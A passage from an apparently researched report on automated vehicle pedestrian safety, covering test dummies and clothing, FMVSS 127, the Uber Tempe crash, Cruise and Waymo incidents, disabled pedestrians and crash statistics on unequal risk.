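The jacket helped the Mazda detect the dummy on darker roads but made it perform worse on the brightest one. With the strips, the Mazda never detected the dummy. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a whole person, but they did not test this.

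Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is, and Kidd and Spivey ran no statistical tests. The impact point also made the task hard. NHTSA judged a crossing test with the same impact point impracticable in the dark at higher speeds and left it out of FMVSS 127. Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent material instead of black, which might help. But AAA also tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear, and its results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Clothing meant to make people visible can therefore keep some systems from detecting them, although the Subaru in Kidd and Spivey's study stopped without contact in all but one run.

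IIHS's earlier comment to NHTSA is compatible with this result, because a system can recognize people of many sizes and still depend on them wearing ordinary clothing. But the comment is much less reassuring than it was in 2024. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design too narrowly, and they recommend testing with more kinds of clothing.

### Standard tests that vary

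A fixed test lets a regulator compare cars fairly, prove a violation and track progress over time. Engineers also know exactly what their systems must detect. But a test can vary and still be repeatable. FMVSS 127 already lets NHTSA choose any car speed within a range, so a carmaker can't prepare for 40 km/h alone. The agency could do the same with clothing by specifying a dozen outfits and choosing one for each test. A laboratory could reproduce any failure by using the same outfit again. Tests could include mobility aids once someone had standardized the dummies, but people like Adam would still be missing unless the tests also varied how the dummies moved.

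Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, wants to reward systems that work outside idealized test conditions, as Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. Carmakers now claim a level of performance under varied conditions, and laboratories verify it. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists the variations for frontal collisions: speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare. In one variation, the adult pedestrian crosses at 8 km/h.

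None of these variations changes the pedestrian's body, clothing or equipment. The adult and child targets in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* follow the same ISO standard as the American dummies. The protocol covers more kinds of road users than FMVSS 127 because it also has cyclist and motorcyclist targets, but its pedestrians are much the same. Using the same dummies saves carmakers money and makes results easier to compare, but it also means that European ratings are unlikely to reveal weaknesses that the American tests miss because of whom the dummies represent.

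### FMVSS 127 in late 2026

No carmaker has to comply with FMVSS 127 yet. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), carmakers petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule, and the agency made small changes that November. On January 17, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' group, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. The Trump administration took office three days later and asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule. The court agreed in February 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

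The dispute is mostly about how well cars must perform, not whom the dummies represent. Carmakers argued that a ban on any contact at higher speeds would force cars to brake for people who merely step toward the curb. Honda proposed allowing contact at up to 15 km/h in the faster tests. NHTSA refused, citing a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid that avoided the dummy in every scenario. But the same document reports that a 2023 Corolla touched the dummy in three of five runs of one dark test, at about 5 km/h or less. The requirement was clearly achievable in 2024, but it is less certain that any car could meet it every time.

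On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final. The agency says that cars from the 2025 model year still have difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars at the same time.

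IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new light vehicles in the United States have some form of automatic braking. Carmakers installed it under a voluntary 2016 pledge that covered low-speed braking behind other vehicles but did not require braking for pedestrians.

The November proposal would also clarify how far a test speed may vary and how NHTSA checks that a system can detect its own malfunctions. The agency is asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars brake unnecessarily, so the performance requirements could still change. The changes announced so far would keep the same dummies, which represent an average man and a child. If NHTSA adopts those changes as they stand, most carmakers will first have to pass the tests in September 2031.

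## Crash investigations and incidents on public roads and sidewalks

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's recorded data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 meters away. The car was traveling at 71 km/h and never braked hard.

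### How the software lost track of Herzberg

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other". To forecast an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. The "other" class had no goal, so the software predicted that those objects would stay where they were. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software treated it as new and did not use its earlier positions.

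| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
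| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Traveling in the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking toward the car's lane the whole time, but none of these forecasts had her walking across the road. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Even when a classification lasted long enough for the software to use past positions, it assumed the wrong goal, because vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane and she was crossing it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that.

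The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still forecast a crossing from a person's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. In one passage, NTSB attributes this failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. But NTSB's description of the design and its later analysis support a narrower account, in which the software could recognize a pedestrian anywhere but did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross.

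It is less clear why the software failed to recognize her. The bicycle is a likely reason, since someone pushing one has the combined outline of a pedestrian and a bicycle, much as a wheelchair user's outline combines a person and a wheeled frame. Darkness is a weaker explanation because most of the classifications came from lidar, which supplies its own light. Neither simulation described in the investigation ran the old software on someone crossing without a bicycle, so the car might have hit her even if she hadn't been pushing one.

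Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it. The median beside the crash site had a brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs told pedestrians to use a crosswalk 116 meters away. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The weakness therefore came from a design choice about a common behavior, and the company had not corrected it after many uneventful trips.

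### The operator, the brakes and the company

An operator who was watching the road might have prevented Herzberg's death despite the wrong forecast. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the collision. It named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause.

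The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow down gently instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

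The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what earlier braking would have achieved. When the emergency began, the car was traveling at 19.3 meters per second, about 22 meters from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 21 \text{ meters}$$

Instant full braking would have just stopped the car before it hit the pedestrian. With a 0.2-second brake delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 km/h. But Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h even without the one-second wait before braking. The limits therefore mattered more than the wait, although Uber adopted both out of concern about false alarms.

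Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the system's stated speed limit for detecting pedestrians was 69 km/h, about the speed of the car. The result is more believable because, in a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing center, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

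Uber's safety practices made each of these failures more dangerous. The company had no dedicated safety manager and rarely reviewed videos of its operators. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have influenced.

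The NTSB did not include the misclassification in its statement of probable cause. The agency treated it as a predictable limitation of unfinished software that Uber should have had other protections against. That makes sense for a test car with an operator. But a driverless car has no one behind the wheel to correct a wrong forecast, so the same error would be a much more important part of the explanation for a crash.

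After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Because Uber knew which crash it had to prevent, this is limited evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Still, keeping the earlier positions should help protect many people who are hard to classify. If Adam were rolling backward into the road, a record of his movement would be useful even if the software kept changing his classification.

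### Cruise's internal tests with children

The detectors in the image audits missed children more often than adults, but investigations of incidents involving children have mostly raised other problems. In 2023, the news site The Intercept published material from internal safety assessments at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to an assessment of simulated driving near a small child, quoted by Electrek, Cruise could not "rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child". In another test, a Cruise vehicle detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a side mirror at 45 km/h. An image benchmark would have counted the detection as a success. The car may have predicted the dummy's position wrongly or left too little room, which a miss rate doesn't measure.

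Cruise replied that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, has zero risk of collision. Its spokesperson put the risk of hitting a child at one collision per 300 million miles of fleet driving, and said the company had since improved on that and that its cars had never hit a child on the road.

The clean record is weak evidence for or against the estimate. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 300 million miles, Cruise would have needed about 900 million miles without such a collision, far more than its fleet ever drove. A rate over all miles is also a poor measure of how carefully a car drives near a school, since most miles have no child nearby. But developers should run simulations that find possible collisions, so the documents alone do not show that Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous. They are the company's own assessments, obtained by journalists, rather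 than a regulator's findings.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account from March, based on video from the car and a school camera. Five vehicles were waiting in line at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, walked toward its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was approaching on the other side of the road at 27 km/h (17 mph). It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries.

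Waymo said its vehicle had performed exactly as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Police said the girl had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Nothing published so far suggests that the detector missed a child who was in view, and an SUV of that size would have hidden most adults too.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened a broader investigation into whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given the time of day, the nearby school and the children around it. The agency is also examining whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits near schools. NHTSA wrote within days of the crash that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB describes a line of traffic. NTSB's account is probably more accurate because it is based on video.

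A small difference in speed could have decided whether the car touched her. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), which summarizes a news article, puts the impact speed below 6 mph and attributes the figure to federal officials, although neither agency's document gives an impact speed. If the figure is right, the same braking from the same place would have stopped any car that started below a speed of:

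$$v = \sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 meters earlier. At a steady 17 mph, the car would have covered that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's account does not give the car's speed in the slower zone, so it's unclear whether the car exceeded the limit there. Either way, a car designed to slow down where children might step out from a line of vehicles outside a school could have been going slowly enough to stop.

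In this case, slowing down only after detecting the child would be too late. The car would need to slow down beforehand, based on its location and the time of day. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may cross in front of it. The rule protects children whom a driver cannot see or whose movements are hard to predict, so a car that obeys it does not need to detect each child.

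According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, some of the company's cars broke the rule by driving on after they had stopped or begun to stop for a bus, while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so a failure to detect it does not fully explain the violations. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

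NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, and Waymo updated its software on November 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the change had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month after the company said it had updated the software, and asked Waymo to stop driving when students were traveling to and from school. In a November 24 email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo filed the recall in December, covering 3,067 vehicles.

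The incidents continued, and by late January 2026 Austin had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to Education Week (2026). NTSB opened its own investigation that month. One of the Austin incidents it is investigating involved a bus on a special-needs route. A child who needs longer to cross, or who does not notice an approaching car, depends even more on drivers waiting until the bus has finished.

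On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a completed recall had fixed the problem. The agency said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after the November 2025 update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total count is not public. Without that count, and the number of school buses the cars met before and after the update, outsiders cannot tell whether violations became more or less frequent. More incidents may have occurred after the update simply because that period was longer. But even a few repeated violations with the same cause would show that the repair was incomplete.

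Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, and schools were closed for part of that time. The recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. As of early December, it is still unclear whether the update worked.

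### Conflicts with disabled people

Incidents involving disabled pedestrians are much less well documented. In August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, an automated shuttle, hit the judo athlete Aramitsu Kitazono, who has impaired vision, at a crossing in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. He missed his event. Toyota said that an operator on board was controlling the turn, and that the sensors detected Kitazono and the shuttle began to brake, but too late. By the company's account, neither the detector nor the automation alone explains the collision. A sighted person might have noticed the shuttle moving and waited. An operator or program that relies on pedestrians to do this puts people with impaired vision at greater risk.

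Delivery robots can endanger someone without touching them. Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote in 2019 that a Starship robot had blocked the curb ramp she needed to get off the street as the traffic lights were about to change. The university paused the robot trial. Her account covers one encounter, but that is enough to show how the danger arises. A person on foot could have stepped onto the curb beside the robot. A test that counted only collisions would have missed the incident, and better detection might not have helped unless the robot's software also treated curb ramps as places to keep clear.

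Claims about cars and wheelchair users on public roads are less well supported. Tyson (2025), in *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy at National Council on Disability Council*, told a federal advisory body that there had been "modeling and anecdotes" of automated vehicles speeding up when they encountered a wheelchair user. She named no vehicle, place or date. Her organization, the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, also published Moura's brief, so the anecdotes may well include Treviranus's informal test. Her remarks justify investigation but are not evidence that such an incident has happened on a street.

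Neither NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have found that an automated vehicle hit someone because it failed to recognize a mobility aid. This could mean that such crashes are very rare, or that people had no easy way to report near misses and no investigator looked into them. The lack of such a finding is weak evidence of safety while automated vehicles operate in a limited number of cities and few pedestrians use mobility aids.

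### From one crash to a group

Investigators with a vehicle's data can explain a failure in detail that crash counts don't provide. The Tempe data showed that the software erased a person's tracking history when it changed their classification. Other developers can check their own software for this flaw. One well-documented case can also disprove a claim that a particular failure cannot happen or has been fixed.

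The Tempe crash file would look the same whether people pushing bicycles faced ten times the usual risk or no extra risk. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires data on many crashes and on how often people in each group encountered the cars. Agencies also choose which cases to investigate, and they favor deaths, incidents involving children and incidents with clear video. Adding up their files would therefore overstate the share of such cases.

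The number of incidents can be uncertain. In October 2023, NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's cars drove safely enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. It closed the investigation after a Cruise recall. Internal emails obtained by 404 Media and described in *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* show that the agency did not know how many such incidents had occurred and was learning of some from videos on Reddit. A person who is nearly hit and has no video of it is unlikely to appear in the agency's count.

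## Crash statistics: who is hurt now and what fleet records can show

Human drivers already endanger some pedestrians more than others. An automated car that was twice as likely to hit a Black pedestrian as a white one would still make Black pedestrians safer if it replaced drivers who hit both far more often. Anyone judging such a disparity therefore needs to know how often the drivers being replaced hit pedestrians of each group.

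### Whom drivers stop for

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) had three Black and three white men take turns waiting at a marked crosswalk in downtown Portland, Oregon, and counted the cars that passed before a driver stopped. The men were in their twenties, matched for height and build, and dressed alike. Over 88 crossings, an average of 2.02 cars passed a Black pedestrian and 0.98 passed a white one. The Black men waited 9.8 seconds, 32% longer than the white men. The first car stopped in 49% of the Black men's crossings and 56% of the white men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2015 journal version reports the same gaps in waiting time and passing cars.

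The analysis treats the crossings as independent, but the same six men made all of them, so one man's habit of standing farther from the curb could have shifted his group's average. The men also stayed on the curb, where Oregon law did not require drivers to stop for them. The experiment therefore measured drivers' courtesy, which may not predict how likely they are to hit someone.

Kahn, McMahon and colleagues ran a larger experiment at another Portland intersection, before and after the city painted a crosswalk there, and reported it in *Racial Bias in Drivers’ Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2017). Without markings, a driver stopped in 60 of 319 crossings, and race made little difference. Once the crosswalk was marked, a driver eventually stopped in 97% of crossings. The first car stopped for 59% of white pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, but Black pedestrians did not wait longer.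 Drivers also left Black men less room, stopping past the stop line in 71% of Black men's crossings and 48% of white men's.

The first study found a gap in waiting time but no clear gap in whether the first driver yielded, and the second found the reverse. Each tested several outcomes, so some of these results may be due to chance. Drivers in Portland probably treat Black pedestrians somewhat worse, but "twice as many cars" is a poor estimate of how much worse.

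Drivers can also treat an unusual pedestrian better than average. Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which drivers yielded more often to people carrying a cane. By contrast, the language models that Yoldas and colleagues tested stopped less often for people described as paralyzed. Software that stopped for everyone waiting at a crosswalk would remove the racial gap, but cane users could lose their current advantage if software failed to recognize canes.

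### Deaths by age, race and light

NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) counts 7,080 pedestrian deaths in US traffic in 2024, or 2.08 per 100,000 residents. About 76% of the deaths happened in the dark. The death rate was highest, at 3.12, among people aged 40 to 44. It was 2.51 for people 65 and older and 0.29 for children under 15.

The low rate for children doesn't account for how much they walk, or when, so it isn't evidence that drivers see them well. Children are probably out less often at night, for example. The low rate also makes national totals a poor guide to children's safety. If child deaths doubled from 172, the total would rise by 2.4%, less than the 3.9% it fell between 2023 and 2024.

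Pedestrian death rates in the United States vary widely by race. *Dangerous by Design 2026* (2026), from Smart Growth America, a group that campaigns for safer streets, puts the rate at 3.7 times the national average for American Indians and Alaska Natives and 1.7 times for Black Americans. Those rates are 7.9 and 3.67 deaths per 100,000 people, against 2.15 overall, according to Streetsblog USA (2026).

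These rates do not show the cause either. People in some groups may walk more, or live beside wide, fast roads without sidewalks, and better driving can only partly offset the danger of such roads. Basic figures can also arrive late. Global Highways reports that the federal death file for 2022 lacked data on race when researchers wanted to use it, because of delays in processing death certificates.

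### Wheelchair users

NHTSA's definition of a pedestrian excludes people in wheelchairs, whom the agency groups with skateboarders and people on scooters. Many wheelchair users are probably counted as pedestrians anyway, because police often do not record the wheelchair.

*Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) compared two lists of wheelchair users killed in road crashes from 2006 to 2012. The federal death file identified 185 people and a newspaper search found 107, but only 37 were on both lists. Nearly all the others found in newspapers were also in the federal file, but without a code for a wheelchair.

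Since the federal codes had caught about a third of the newspaper deaths, Kraemer and Benton assumed that they had caught about a third of all such deaths. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. With a correction for small samples, it gives:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(185+1)(107+1)}{37+1} - 1 \approx 528$$

Survey data put wheelchair use among Americans over those years at 25.5 million person-years. The death rate was therefore 2.07 per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 2.54). The rate for the whole population was 1.52, so wheelchair users had a 36% higher risk.

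That result depends heavily on the estimated number of deaths missing from both lists. Together the lists contain 255 people, while about 388 deaths would match the general population's rate. If the lists had shared 51 deaths instead of 37, the estimated excess would have disappeared. The method also assumes that the lists are independent. If police were more likely to note a wheelchair in crashes that made the news, the true total is higher than 528. If newspapers and police tended to notice different kinds of deaths, the true total is lower. Kraemer and Benton also left out news stories that mentioned only a "scooter", which could mean a mobility scooter or a moped. This probably made their estimate too low.

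The excess was limited to men. Men in wheelchairs died at a rate of 3.95 per 100,000, compared with 2.15 for all men, while the rate for women in wheelchairs was slightly below that for all women. All these rates are per person, not per trip. If wheelchair users make half as many trips along streets as other people, a 36% higher risk per person means 2.7 times the risk per trip.

About 48% of the wheelchair users' deaths that Kraemer and Benton could examine happened in full daylight, compared with 20% of all pedestrian deaths in 2024, so darkness seems to explain a smaller share of them. In 76% of the crashes, there was no record of the driver trying to avoid the collision. Human drivers may also be bad at noticing someone who sits low, in which case a detector that misses some wheelchair users could still be an improvement.

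### Automatic braking by day and in the dark

Enough ordinary cars already have pedestrian automatic emergency braking for researchers to measure its effect on real crashes. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year in cars with and without the system, using models on which it was optional. As a check, she also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash the system could not affect, which helps correct for differences in how much and where people drive. Buyers who pay for a safety option may still be more careful drivers.

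The systems cut pedestrian crashes by 32% to 33% in daylight or under street lighting, but made no difference on unlit roads in the dark, where more than a third of pedestrian deaths occur, according to the *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) from IIHS and HLDI, its sister organization for insurance data. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's injury research blog reports a reduction of about a third on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph and no reduction at 50 mph or more.

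The 27% average for all crashes overstates how much the systems would reduce deaths. Even if they prevented a third of all deaths except those in the dark on unlit roads, the total would fall by no more than about 22%. The average also doesn't show that people walking along unlit or fast roads had no measurable benefit. Newer systems do better at night, as AAA's track tests showed, so a repeat of the study might find a benefit there too. The repeat would still need to record who the pedestrians were to show whether children or wheelchair users benefit as much as other people.

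### Waymo's record with pedestrians

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 93 that the company estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The estimate of 93 starts from police records of crashes on the same kinds of roads in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Its count for its own cars includes any injury that someone reported or alleged, whoever was at fault.

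With a count of only seven, chance alone puts the reduction anywhere from 84% to 97%, assuming the benchmark is exact. The benchmark is a larger source of doubt. It works out at 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles, while *Rise of the machines*, an independent study by IIHS researchers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found only 0.08 for human drivers across four urban areas. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes accounts for part of this difference, and most of the rest presumably comes from its weighting toward dense districts, where cars meet more pedestrians. The allowance may be too large, since a comparison with hospital data in *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* suggests that federal data omit only about 16% of nonfatal pedestrian injuries.

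The table compares Waymo's seven crashes with different benchmarks. All the figures except the first row's estimate of 93 are rough calculations from the published rates.

| Human benchmark | Expected crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's, assuming 32% unreported | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Waymo's, assuming 16% unreported | 75 | 91% | 81–96% |
| Waymo's, police-reported only | 63 | 89% | 77–96% |
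| Teoh and colleagues' rate | 23 | 69% | 37–88% |

The last row is biased against Waymo, because it doesn't adjust for street density and compares all of the company's reported injuries with only those crashes that reached the police. It still shows a large reduction, so Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer pedestrians than average drivers would. The average driver is a low standard, though, because the average includes drunk drivers. NHTSA estimates that a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit was involved in 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024.

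Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's crash record over about 50 million driverless miles, through the end of 2024, with that of human drivers. All three researchers read Waymo's crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. Only one of the crashes involved a pedestrian. That put the pedestrian crash rate 76% below the human one, with a confidence interval from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase. At that mileage, there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion about pedestrians overall, let alone about a small group of them.

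### What crash reports leave out

Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but not how far the vehicles drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a pedestrian injury rate for any other company.

NHTSA's reports have fields for details such as injury severity, lighting, seat belts and the vehicle's movement before the crash. Teoh and colleagues used no field for skin tone, disability or mobility aid, and neither did Jang (2026) in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an analysis of 2,450 incidents in these reports. Waymo describes no such field in the data it publishes. A wheelchair would therefore appear in a report only if the company mentioned it in its written description of the crash.

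Those descriptions are unreliable for this purpose. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all of them contained redactions, and some were blacked out entirely. Jang compared a language model's answers about the descriptions with the coded fields. The descriptions omitted the airbag deployment in at least 18% of the crashes that had one, and the police agency in at least 46% of the crashes where a coded field named one. Companies may well omit canes too, so a search that finds none is weak evidence that nobody was carrying one.

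The federal file on traffic deaths is more informative because it has codes for wheelchairs and eventually adds race from death certificates. But it covers only deaths, its wheelchair codes are incomplete, and race is a crude substitute for skin tone.

A new field in the crash reports would supply only part of the missing data, because a group's risk also depends on how often the cars encounter its members. Automated cars record the people they pass, so a company could have annotators label a random sample of encounters and publish the totals without any images. If the company used its own detector to count people instead, the totals would leave out anyone the detector misses.

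### How many miles would reveal a doubled risk?

Suppose a fleet has $r$ pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, and a group makes up a share $s$ of the pedestrians it meets. At ordinary risk, the group would have $r \times s$ crashes per million miles. Detecting a doubling takes enough driving for about nine expected crashes at ordinary risk. Chance would then produce 15 or more only about 4% of the time, while a doubled risk would produce that many about 79% of the time. The distance needed, in millions of miles, is:

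$$M = \frac{9}{r \times s}$$

Waymo's seven crashes in 271.3 million miles give $r = 0.026$. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, as assumed earlier, the answer is about 174 billion miles, more than 600 times what Waymo has driven. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study covered about 222 billion miles in total.

| Group's share of encounters | Miles needed at Waymo's crash rate | Miles needed at Waymo's human benchmark |
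|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 174 billion | 13 billion |
| 1 in 50 | 17 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 1 in 5 | 1.7 billion | 130 million |

These figures are minimums, because they assume that the crash rate for everyone else is known exactly and that every report identifies the group correctly. The table also implies that a safer fleet must drive farther before anyone can tell whether its remaining crashes fall unfairly on one group, because it has fewer crashes to analyze.

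Injury counts would therefore take too long to show whether a small group is at higher risk, but close calls are much more common. If they were 1,000 times as frequent as injuries, 174 million miles would be enough to detect a doubled rate of close calls with wheelchair users, and Waymo has already driven farther than that. Waymo would have to define a close call, label the people involved and release the counts. It would also have to show that more close calls mean more injuries, because a car may not record a close call with a person it never detects.

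### How a small group can lose while the total improves

Let $\rho_A$ be the fleet's injury rate for most people, as a fraction of the human rate, and $\rho_B$ the same fraction for a group that accounts for a share $s$ of the injuries human drivers cause. The overall fraction is:

$$\rho = (1-s)\rho_A + s\rho_B$$

Suppose wheelchair users make up $s = 1/500$ of the people injured by human drivers. If a fleet injured them at five times the human rate but cut injuries to everyone else by 93%, total injuries would still fall by 92%.

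Waymo's record could not rule out that its cars pose five times the risk to wheelchair users that human drivers do. Human drivers would be expected to have 93 crashes over the same 271.3 million miles, with wheelchair users accounting for about 0.19 of them. A fivefold risk would raise that to 0.93, which still leaves a 39% chance of no such crash. If wheelchair users had instead benefited as much as everyone else, that chance would be about 99%. A record with no such crash would therefore be only weak evidence that they had benefited equally. One wheelchair user among the seven injury crashes would be a warning sign, because that would be very unlikely if the benefit were equal.

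The total is more informative about larger groups. By Waymo's benchmark, any group that would have suffered more than about 8% of the injuries under human drivers cannot have had more injuries with Waymo, even if it accounted for all seven crashes. Children made up about 9% of the pedestrians injured nationally in 2024, so they barely meet that condition and would not meet it with a lower benchmark. Even a group that meets it could have benefited much less than everyone else. Neither the overall reduction nor the missing data on disabled pedestrians can prove whether they are safer or in greater danger.

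## Moral arguments about who may be left with the risk

Suppose better data showed that automated cars had made streets safer for most pedestrians but not for wheelchair users. People who accepted the data could still disagree about whether companies should keep using the cars. Their dispute would be over whether a system that lowers total harm is acceptable when some people gain less from it than others, or end up worse off.

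Three situations are easy to confuse. Everyone may gain, but unequally; some people may lose while the total improves; or everyone's risk may fall in the same proportion, which preserves an existing disadvantage. Which one has happened depends on what the system replaces. The invented software update described earlier lowered the overall miss rate but raised it for a small group, B. The table adds a row, also invented, for human drivers, who fail to notice some people too.

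| | Everyone else missed (of 9,800) | Group B missed (of 200) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 196 (2%) | 80 (40%) | 276 |
| Old software | 98 (1%) | 40 (20%) | 138 |
| New software | 49 (0.5%) | 50 (25%) | 99 |

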